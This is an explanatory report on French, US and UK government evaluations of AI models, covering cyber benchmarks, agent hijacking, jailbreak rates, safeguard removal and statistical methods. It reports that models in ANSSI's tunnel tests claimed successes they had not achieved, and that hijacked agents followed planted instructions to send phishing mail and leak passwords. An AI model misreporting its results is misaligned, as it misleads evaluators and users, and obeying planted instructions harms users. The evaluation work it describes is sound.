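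That analysis dealt with attacks on AI and did not measure how any particular model performs. ANSSI warned that when an AI system behaves strangely, investigators find it particularly hard to tell whether someone has attacked it and to repair the damage. It therefore advised organisations to design their computer systems to keep working if the AI component is unavailable for a long time.

ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* lists four areas of the December work: cybersecurity, AI agents, chemical and biological risks, and information manipulation. The researchers measured how far models can contribute to an attack on a computer system, what sensitive knowledge of chemistry and biology models share, and, for information manipulation, what positions models take on narratives in public debate.

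ANSSI, Inria and PEReN published a technical report on the cybersecurity tests. Their starting point was that advanced models can analyse source code, reason about mathematics and carry out complex technical tasks. These abilities could help defenders find vulnerabilities quickly, but they could also help attackers find them first.

Boero (2026), in *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux*, describes the tests, which involved flaws in the Linux kernel, a forged signature and a replica of a road tunnel. The kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. In the replica, models took control of the ventilation fans, which in a real tunnel clear smoke from a fire. Boero judged that the models stumbled as much as they impressed. They also reported successes they had not achieved.

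An agent's false claims of success cause problems for both evaluators and users. In a hypothetical test, an agent attempts 100 attacks, succeeds in 30, and claims success in those 30 and 20 others. An evaluator who relied on its claims would record a success rate of 50% instead of 30%. With a replica, the evaluator can avoid this error by checking whether the fans stopped. If a company used the same agent to look for holes in its own software, two in five of the agent's reports would be wrong, and an engineer would have to investigate every report.

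In the tunnel test, a single takeover of the fans is evidence only of capability. To measure reliability, testers would need the model's success rate over many attempts, preferably in several tunnels with different control systems.

The test of information manipulation is harder to design, because there is no equivalent of a fan to check. Roche told the deputies that he considers fake images and videos fairly easy to detect, and sees a deeper problem in foreign actors manipulating AI models themselves. His secretariat already runs Viginum, a service that detects foreign interference online. Viginum looks mainly for networks of fake accounts and websites that spread a message artificially, so that it does not have to act as a "ministry of truth". A tester who asks a chatbot about a contested subject, however, has only the answer to examine. INESIA could ask the same question in many wordings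 and count how often the model repeats a false narrative, but somebody would first have to decide which narratives are false. That is easy for a claim about the date of an election, but not for one about who is to blame for a war.

### More security than everyday performance

All four areas concern national security. ANSSI states that all this work is meant to adapt the state's response to the risks AI poses to national security. LeMagIT's *IA et sécurité* (2026) also presented INESIA's work as an analysis of the risks of advanced AI to national security, so this description does not come only from ANSSI, which is itself a security agency.

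INESIA's published output is much narrower than the mission Le Voyer described. The institute has made the most visible progress on securing advanced models. France's work on the reliability and performance of ordinary systems consists of the leaderboard project, the new Inria programme and LNE's own evaluations, many of which are older than the institute. LNE has the most experience of any member in testing products that people use every day, but it is the only one that did not co-publish the December report.

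The December work appears to support regulation only in part. ANSSI says it helps to implement the AI Act, which is plausible because tests of whether a model can assist a cyberattack or reveal dangerous biological information are relevant to systemic risk. This is the Act's term for large-scale risks posed by the most capable general-purpose models, which the AI Office supervises. But Le Voyer had promised protocols for Articles 8 to 15, and a test on a road tunnel will be of little help to a manufacturer who wants to know how accurate a medical device must be or how to prove its accuracy.

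INESIA's priorities for 2027 are to strengthen its evaluation methods, develop French expertise in adversarial testing, follow the diagnosis of incidents, and work more closely with other evaluators in France and abroad. Better methods and closer ties with French laboratories could also benefit high-risk systems, but none of the priorities is specifically about them.

### LNE as adviser and service provider

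LNE helps the state support regulation and also serves the companies that have to comply. When it announced its role in INESIA, it promoted its "solutions and facilities" for meeting the challenges of the AI Act. This dual role creates a conflict of interest, because LNE can gain if regulators adopt requirements that its services can test.

In Prissma, for example, LNE was helping to decide how much simulation an approval scheme for autonomous vehicles should accept while it was building a simulation laboratory that it intended to use in the project. The project's partners also included the car parts maker Valeo and the Paris transport operator RATP, both of which had an interest in a workable scheme. Outsiders therefore need some way to check whether LNE bent the protocol in its own favour, although none of this is evidence that it did.

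There is a decent case for letting one laboratory do both jobs. Few organisations know how to test a robot whose performance changes with the light, and officials without such experience could easily write a requirement that nobody can measure. LNE also belongs to the state, so it has no private shareholders. State ownership brings a different pressure, however, because a bad result for a leading French model would be awkward for both LNE and the DGE, which promotes French industry and helps to steer INESIA. LNE's 2021 report introduced its government funding for LEIA under a heading about promoting AI "made in France".

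LNE's announcement does not describe any separation between its advice to the state and its services to companies. The AI Act requires notified bodies, which certify certain high-risk systems, to be independent of the providers they assess, but that rule does not specify who should write the test methods. An ethics and scientific committee and the data protection authority both oversee Viginum, and INESIA could adopt similar outside oversight. The most useful safeguard for LNE would probably be to publish its full protocols and enough sample data for a competing laboratory to run the same test and compare the results.

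## The US government's assessments of DeepSeek and GLM models

LNE works under officials who promote French industry. CAISI is in a similar position, because it belongs to the US Commerce Department and many of its published evaluations compare American models with Chinese ones. Since September 2025 it has assessed models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. All the models are open-weight, so CAISI could download and test them without asking the developers.

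### The DeepSeek report of September 2025

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of them for performance. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

On almost every benchmark, the best American model beat V3.1, which was DeepSeek's best. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. In December 2025, CAISI published a table with many of the scores when it assessed Moonshot's new model, Kimi K2 Thinking. These are some of them, in per cent:

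| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
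| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 | 93.1 |

American models had a big lead in hacking and almost none in general knowledge. In software repair, Opus 4 completed 22% more tasks than V3.1, a gap of 12 percentage points, so reading "over 20% more" as percentage points overstates the difference on this benchmark. The best American model varied by benchmark. Opus 4 led in software repair but scored below V3.1 in science and mathematics. Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on the mathematics test, although CAISI considered the Kimi model only a modest improvement on V3.1.

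CAISI compared what users would pay for similar performance. One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 across the 13 performance benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini.

The security tests measured robustness against two kinds of attack. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, to make it abandon its user's task and follow them instead. CAISI found that agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. The announcement gives only the ratio, which would be the same for hijacking rates of 12% and 1% as for rates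 of 96% and 8%. The first case would be a far smaller problem for a company using the DeepSeek agent.

The announcement is clearer about jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that it gets past a model's safeguards. R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, while the American reference models responded to 8%.

CAISI measured political censorship by asking models about sensitive subjects and checking their answers for Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading narratives as American models. CAISI later found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with an average of about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, so a test in English alone would have missed most of the effect. The model was minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded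 its set of questions by then, so these percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier DeepSeek results.

As with INESIA's work on information manipulation, someone has to decide which narratives are false. In this case, an American agency judged a rival government's statements. Many of those judgements may be easy, but outsiders would need to see the questions and the list of narratives to confirm that.

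Adoption is harder to measure for open-weight models, because a developer cannot see what people do with a downloaded copy. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' queries to many models. That was about 25% more than the American open-weight model that CAISI used for comparison. This seems to conflict with the announcement's claim that DeepSeek lagged in adoption, although the claim may still be true if closed American models are included.

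Models can also rank differently by downloads than by queries, because one company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while a thousand hobbyists may download it and never run it again. In its first month, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads as R1 and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss had in theirs.

### The Commerce Secretary's account of the results

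Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the announcement that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He added that this weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

Elsewhere in the same announcement, CAISI wrote more cautiously that the shortcomings in security and censorship "may pose a risk" to application developers, consumers and national security. "Trailing far behind" is a fair description of the hacking results but not of those in science and general knowledge. Lutnick also drew a conclusion about foreign AI in general from tests of one company's models.

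*The DeepSeek Report* (2025), a commentary by the agency Winsome Marketing, argued that the timing of the government's report and the rhetoric around it made it impossible to read as a purely technical assessment. It did not claim that the findings were wrong. The argument about timing is weak, since the next congressional elections were more than a year away, but the one about rhetoric is hard to dispute because Lutnick called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI".

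President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models. Lutnick had created the center three months earlier, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described it as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". According to NIST, the center's tasks include assessing "adversary" systems for security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence, and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards.

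A mandate like this can produce a lopsided public record even if every measurement is accurate. CAISI publishes detailed accounts of the weaknesses of Chinese models, while most of its pre-release tests of American models remain unpublished.

FDD, a national security think tank in Washington, quickly used the results in *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), which said the United States appeared to be winning a head-to-head contest "for now". The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) was less optimistic. It listed "near-frontier performance" among the reasons American companies were adopting Chinese models, and said the United States lacked an open-weight alternative that could compete on price and performance. It also warned that these models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

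Some of CAISI's later findings were favourable to Chinese models, which is the best reason to think that politics did not decide its results. In 2026 it found that one Chinese model was cheaper than its American equivalent and that another was surprisingly hard to hijack.

### The aggregate capability score

A simple average of benchmark scores is a bad way to compare models that have taken different tests. A student with 60% on a hard exam may know more than one with 80% on an easy exam. CAISI's 2026 reports instead estimate an aggregate capability score, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number and accounts for the difficulty of the tasks. The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams.

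The appendix of CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the exact model. Each AI model has a capability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the AI model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

If a model's capability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ), its probability of solving the task (p) is 50%. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the models' results on every task.

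The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. In this statistical model they equal e^(θ − δ), so raising an AI model's capability by a fixed amount multiplies its odds on every task by the same factor. On CAISI's charts, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds by 10, so a 200-point increase multiplies them by the square root of 10, or about 3.16.

Take a task that a model solves half the time, which means odds of 1. With 200 more points the odds would be 3.16, and the probability 3.16 / 4.16, or 76%. With 400 more points the odds would be 10 and the probability 10 / 11, or 91%. The effect in percentage points is smaller on tasks that are already easy for the model:

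| Chance of solving the task now | With 200 more points | With 400 more points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 26% | 53% |
| 50% | 76% | 91% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

Only differences between scores matter. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every capability and every difficulty, all the predictions would stay the same.

Because the method estimates how difficult tasks are, it can also estimate a model's overall score when the model hasn't attempted all of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted only some of the challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond, a hacking benchmark, and CAISI used those results to estimate an overall score of 32%.

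CAISI says it chose this version of item response theory because it is simple and predicts results well. But this simple model assumes that each task has the same difficulty for all AI systems. If two systems attempt the same equally weighted tasks, the one that solves more of them gets the higher score, regardless of which ones it solves. A system that is very good at mathematics and very bad at hacking can therefore get the same score as one with the opposite strengths.

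### How a score becomes "eight months behind"

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) estimated these scores, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Aggregate capability score |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,260 ± 28 |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 |

GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4, which means its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

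To convert the gap in scores into a lag in months, CAISI plots each model's score against its release date and draws a straight trend line for each country through the models that set a national record when they came out. The horizontal distance between the lines shows how long ago American models reached the current level of Chinese models. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, and the trend lines were also roughly eight months apart.

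The statistical uncertainty in V4's score has little effect on this estimate. If GPT-5 scored around 800 and the American record reached 1,260 eight months later, the top American score rose by an average of nearly 60 points a month. At that rate, V4's 28-point margin of error corresponds to about two weeks.

The choice of benchmarks matters much more. DeepSeek's technical report put V4 roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. V4 did worse on several tests that DeepSeek had left out, including PortBench, a private software benchmark, and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. It solved 46% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 79% for GPT-5.5. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance. That counters the suspicion that it looked for tests that a Chinese model would fail, but does not establish that its mix of tests is right for a particular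 user.

CAISI also chose to give equal weight to each of five subject areas, and to each benchmark within an area. Its table of V4's results includes three mathematics tests but only one test of abstract reasoning. With those four tests, the abstract reasoning test would count three times as much as each mathematics test. V4 was nearly level with GPT-5.5 in mathematics but far behind in abstract reasoning, so a different weighting could shorten the lag.

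An estimate in months also assumes that progress continues at a similar pace. Suppose a Chinese model is 320 points behind. If the American frontier has been rising by 40 points a month, the lag is eight months, but at 80 points a month the same gap is four months. The estimate is also not a forecast, because the developers of V4 might need more or less than eight months to match GPT-5.5, depending on their chips, their methods and how much they can learn from existing models.

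### What DeepSeek V4 costs

To compare costs, CAISI looked for an American model that was not significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks and did not cost significantly more per token, the small unit of text that developers charge for. Only GPT-5.4 mini met both conditions. Its aggregate capability score was 51 points lower than V4's, but the margin of error on that difference is about 54 points if the errors in the two scores are independent, so the models may be equally capable.

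V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI left out PortBench because CAISI's cost method could not yet handle partial credit, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini.

The range is wide partly because V4 costs more than GPT-5.4 mini for new input but less for output and recently processed input. A million tokens of new input cost $1.74 for V4 and $0.75 for GPT-5.4 mini, and a million tokens of output cost $3.48 and $4.50, respectively. The developers charged a lower "cached" price for input the model had recently processed, about $0.015 per million tokens for V4 and $0.075 for GPT-5.4 mini.

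At these prices, an agent that reads 20,000 tokens of new input, uses 500,000 cached tokens by rereading its notes, and writes 10,000 tokens would cost about 7.7 cents with V4 and about 9.8 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. Summarizing a new 100,000-token document in 2,000 tokens would cost about 18 cents with V4 and about 8 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. A buyer who knows only that V4 is usually cheaper could easily choose the more expensive model for their task.

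CAISI compares the full cost of each task, so producing more text raises a model's cost. It includes only tasks that both models solved. This keeps a model from appearing cheaper because it gives up quickly, but it also leaves out the money users spend on failed attempts.

### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). By then the model had been publicly downloadable for a month, so the results could inform users but not affect the release.

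The report compares Z.ai's claims with CAISI's results. Z.ai had called GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks and placed its capability roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI broadly accepted the first claim but disagreed with the second. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored significantly below Opus 4.6, an older model. Z.ai had not published benchmark results for cyber capability, agent security or safeguards, so CAISI had no developer claims to check in those areas.

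CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release. It did not give a percentage for "probably", but the scores show why it hedged. GLM-5.2 beat DeepSeek V4 by 1.7 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified and by one point on each of two science benchmarks, but trailed by 2.1 points on PortBench. These differences are all smaller than the statistical noise. GLM-5.2's clearest lead was in hacking, where it scored 39% on CTF-Archive-Diamond against an estimated 32% for DeepSeek V4. Many small leads together can be better evidence than any one of them, but they are hardly enough for certainty.

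CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar on cyber tasks to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. UK AISI's own tests gave a compatible result. They put GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier on narrow cyber tasks and seven months behind on long cyber exercises that the model had to complete by itself. Earlier open-weight models, from January to September 2025, had been six to ten months behind.

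The estimated overall Chinese lag was eight months for V4 and six for GLM-5.2. The lag may have shrunk, but part of the change may come from the different set of benchmarks. The table of GLM-5.2's results has no abstract reasoning test, and V4 had done badly in that area.

A private ranking gave a more favorable impression of GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *A cheap Chinese AI model is closing in on Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that the model had risen to fourth place on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and was available at a fraction of the price of American models. This does not necessarily contradict CAISI's assessment, because a rank does not show how far a model trails those above it.

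CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers rather than through Z.ai's service, so Z.ai never saw the private test questions. However, CAISI warns that tests of the hosted service might give different results, especially for security and safeguards, because a hosting company can add its own filters.

Running a model also involves choices that can reduce its performance. CAISI used a compressed version, which stores each of the model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own customers. To check for mistakes, CAISI repeated two of the developer's published tests, one in science and one in mathematics, and got the same results. The check is sensible, but it might not reveal a fault in how the model uses software tools, which could sharply lower an agent's score on PortBench.

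The safeguards differed between the two halves of the report:

| Type of test | American models | GLM-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | Safeguards in the service off, safeguards in the model on | Safeguards in the model on |
| Security and safeguards | Both on | Safeguards in the model on, nothing added |

This is reasonable, since the first half measures what a model can do at its best and the second what an ordinary user would encounter. But the capability scores do not measure how much help a hacker can get. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known browser flaw into a working attack, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. The public version of GPT-5.5 has safeguards that may block such work, whereas anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets the full capability that CAISI measured. For a criminal, GPT-5.5's advantage may therefore be much smaller than the table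 suggests, and GLM-5.2 may even be more useful.

### A private software test and a public one

In PortBench, the model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. CAISI then runs hidden tests on the new version and reports the percentage it passes. CAISI built the benchmark and keeps it private.

SWE-Bench Verified is public. It contains real problems from well-known open-source projects, and the model has to change the code to fix them. The scores, in per cent with one standard error, were:

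| Model | PortBench | SWE-Bench Verified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 75.3 ± 2.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 73.6 ± 2.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 80.1 ± 2.5 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |

GLM-5.2 scores 36 points below GPT-5.5 on PortBench, a private test, and fewer than six points below it on SWE-Bench Verified, a public one. The standard error of each gap is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two models' standard errors. For PortBench it is about 5.2 points, so the gap is about seven standard errors wide and chance is not a plausible explanation. For SWE-Bench Verified it is about 2.7 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 11 points for the gap, so the models might be almost equal on that test.

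The margins in this table are standard errors, unlike the 95% intervals on CAISI's aggregate capability scores. GLM-5.2's 95% interval on PortBench is roughly 33% to 51%.

Contamination is an obvious possible explanation, since the projects in SWE-Bench Verified and the human programmers' fixes are public, while PortBench's tests are hidden.

However, the American models' scores complicate this explanation. Opus 4.8 also scored 26 points lower on PortBench than on SWE-Bench Verified, and it beat GPT-5.5 on the public test but lost to it by 17 points on the private one. If a large drop proved contamination, Anthropic would be nearly as suspect as Z.ai. A simpler possibility is that the tests measure different skills. Fixing one problem in a large project mostly requires finding the right few lines, while rewriting a whole program requires keeping many details consistent for a long time.

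Another possible explanation is that SWE-Bench Verified is too easy to separate strong models. CAISI's odds can be used to check this roughly, by treating each average score as the chance of solving a typical task. The gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 is then about 58 points of aggregate capability on the public test and about 278 on the private one. The easiness of the public test therefore probably does not explain most of the difference, although the calculation is crude because both benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks.

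The test conditions may also affect the scores. CAISI used the same general-purpose scaffold for all models and limited how much text each could process. The limit was twice as high for PortBench as for SWE-Bench Verified, so a capable but wordy model could reach it before finishing a task on SWE-Bench Verified but not on PortBench. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its instructions, scaffold and limits.

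CAISI could tell these explanations apart by writing new tasks in the style of SWE-Bench Verified, using problems that programmers fixed after the models' training ended. If GLM-5.2 did much worse on the new tasks than on the old ones and GPT-5.5 did not, contamination would be the likely cause.

PortBench has its own weakness as a held-out benchmark. CAISI tested the Chinese models on its own servers but sent its questions to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models over the internet. PortBench's tasks have therefore passed through cloud services for American models but not Z.ai's. This makes the comparison between countries slightly uneven, though it isn't evidence that anyone trained on the tasks.

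### Mathematics tests with little room left

All five models scored between 95% and 100% on CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks, which consist of difficult school competition problems. GLM-5.2 did not lead on any of them, but it was always within 2.2 percentage points of the top score. These tests can still show that a model is weak at this kind of mathematics, but they are of little use for ranking strong models.

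For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, which asks for an explanation, a short final answer and a confidence level. CAISI notes that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. That difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst models on any of the three tests, so the rankings are fragile, and a change of prompt could move a model from first place to last.

Using the developer's prompt was reasonable in a capability test. But the standard error of 0.8 points for GLM-5.2's 98.6% score on one test does not include the effect of changing the prompt. A school that uses the model with its own instructions may get a lower score.

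One of the reported margins of error also understates the uncertainty. GPT-5.5 scored 100.0% ± 0.0 on a benchmark of 30 problems. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero whenever every answer is right, since there is no variation to measure. If the 30 problems were a random sample from a larger set of similar ones, a model that could solve only 90.5% of that set would still get a perfect score about one time in 20.

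### GLM-5.2's security and safeguards

CAISI tested agent hijacking in a simulated office, where the agent worked with invented emails, calendars and documents. It tried 31 publicly known attacks, picked the most effective one for each model and situation, and then tested that attack in separate scenarios. None of the selected attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. This result differs sharply from DeepSeek's in 2025, which shows the risk of generalising from one Chinese company to all of them.

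Developers can train a model to resist publicly known attacks, a problem similar to contamination. CAISI therefore also used an automated system that searches for new attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models and fewer than the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, which may be why CAISI wrote that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

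GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were mixed. CAISI gave each model 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved developing a multi-step attack but contained no overtly malicious language, and the model refused none of them. This suggests that GLM-5.2's safeguards respond more to the wording of a request than to the work it involves.

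GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biological questions than the American models, and in more detail, although it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but didn't check whether the details were correct. A fluent but wrong answer would therefore count against a model's safeguards even though it might be useless to an attacker. Public jailbreaks often reduced the amount of detail in GLM-5.2's answers, an effect that counting refusals alone would have missed.

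All of these tests leave GLM-5.2's own safeguards in place. People who run an open-weight model themselves can remove such safeguards, so CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. The company's description, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model uses the same base model as its predecessor and that every gain came from post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour and skills. Z.ai reported a 50% improvement on its own coding benchmark. It also said that GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on tests of exploiting software flaws, a faster gain in cyber capability than the company had expected.

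For that reason, Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay could help people who use Z.ai's own service, but it offers less protection once the weights are public.

CAISI also assessed GLM-5.3, and as of early December 2026 this was the most recent model assessment in NIST's list of CAISI news. It followed a joint test with UK AISI in which NIST reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 on preliminary cyber evaluations.

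日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute, which published its results on 30 October, found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, which agrees with Z.ai's claim. Doubling GLM-5.2's 21.4% on CAISI's version of ExploitBench would give about 43%, slightly above the 40.7% that GPT-5.5 scored with its service's safeguards switched off. The Japanese and Chinese figures may come from different tests, so the 43% figure is only an indication of how much two months of post-training could change the comparison.

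## The joint British and American test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Until then, people could use the model but not download it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* that K3 topped coding leaderboards within a day and that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, thought it showed "how you lose the AI race".

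CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability and published preliminary findings on 23 July, four days before the model's weights were due to be released. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 performed significantly below the best American models but above GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot later published the weights, according to TechInformed. NIST updated the findings on 12 August without saying what had changed, but the main results still match those that journalists reported in July.

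### What a week of testing can offer

The timing of the test mattered because nobody can recall published weights. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them, repair its safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer loses these options once copies of its model's weights are in circulation. Early testing might persuade a developer to delay a release, although neither agency could make a Chinese company do so. Early testing also gives companies some warning of what attackers will soon be able to run on their own computers.

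The agencies ran only some of their tests, which they attributed to the way K3 was hosted. A quick test is better at showing that a model can do something than at ruling it out, because a failure may mean that the testers had too little time to find the right settings. UK AISI said it would test K3 on the same basis as other open-weight models once the weights were public, but as of 25 November its list of publications included no report of such a test.

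### Browser flaws and a simulated company

For the first test, the agencies used ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model receives the vulnerable software and the patch that fixed it, and tries to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. These exploits are difficult to build, and Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working one for any one of these flaws.

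Lee and Brumley (2026) objected in *ExploitBench* that earlier benchmarks graded such work only as a pass or a fail, and often counted a crash as a pass. *ExploitBench* divides the work into 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code on the target. A program checks each milestone, so a model gets no credit for falsely claiming success, which some models did in INESIA's tests.

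CAISI reports the percentage of available milestones that a model reaches, not the percentage of vulnerabilities it exploits. K3's score of 32% corresponds to about five of the 16 milestones per vulnerability, and K3 never reached the last milestone.

Results can depend heavily on how testers run the benchmark. Lee and Brumley tried sending models occasional reminders to submit their work or keep going. With reminders, GPT-5.5 reached the third of five levels on 22 vulnerabilities, up from 13, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it on 8, down from 16. Their main results count a milestone if the model reached it in any of three attempts, so they measure capability. Mythos Preview reached the last milestone on 18 vulnerabilities, but typically in only two of the three attempts.

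The second test was a cyber range, a simulated network on which people or models can practise attacks. The range, "The Last Ones", represents a company with about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, ending with the theft of data from a protected database. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

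| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models (average) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Vulnerabilities with the last milestone reached | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on the range | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 also completed the whole range once, though it did not fully exploit any browser flaw. These results are compatible because the simulated company is deliberately vulnerable, while V8 is among the best-protected software in wide use.

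### What ten attempts can establish

K3 completed the range in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven. With so few attempts, the usual method of calculating a confidence interval is unreliable. For one success in ten, it gives a range from about −9% to 29%, even though a success rate cannot be negative.

The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every true success rate p that is reasonably compatible with the observed share of successes, s, in n attempts. For a 95% interval, the condition is

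|s − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

If K3's true rate were 40%, the standard error for ten attempts would be √(0.4 × 0.6 / 10), or 15.5 percentage points. The observed 10% is 30 points lower, or 1.94 standard errors, so 40% is just inside the interval.

| Completions in ten attempts | 95% Wilson interval |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0–28% |
| 1 (Kimi K3) | 2–40% |
| 3 | 11–60% |
| 6 | 31–83% |
| 7 | 40–89% |

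K3's true success rate on the range might be 2% or 40%. The American model with seven completions is almost certainly more reliable than K3, but ten attempts each are too few to show by how much. If two models had the same success rate and completed eight of 20 attempts between them, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would occur only about 2% of the time. If they completed seven between them, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur about 6% of the time.

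Earlier results on the same range illustrate the noise. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 had completed it twice in ten attempts, and UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later gave the figure as three. The difference is not evidence of improvement.

Chance also affects the headline result. If K3's true success rate is 10%, it had a 35% chance (0.9^10) of failing all ten attempts, in which case the agencies would have reported no completions for the same model.

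More attempts would narrow the interval. Ten completions in 100 would give a range of about 6% to 17%. UK AISI estimates that a full run with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 costs roughly $85, so 100 attempts would cost about $8,500. For a model at that price, money is probably not the main obstacle to running more attempts.

### Average steps and completions

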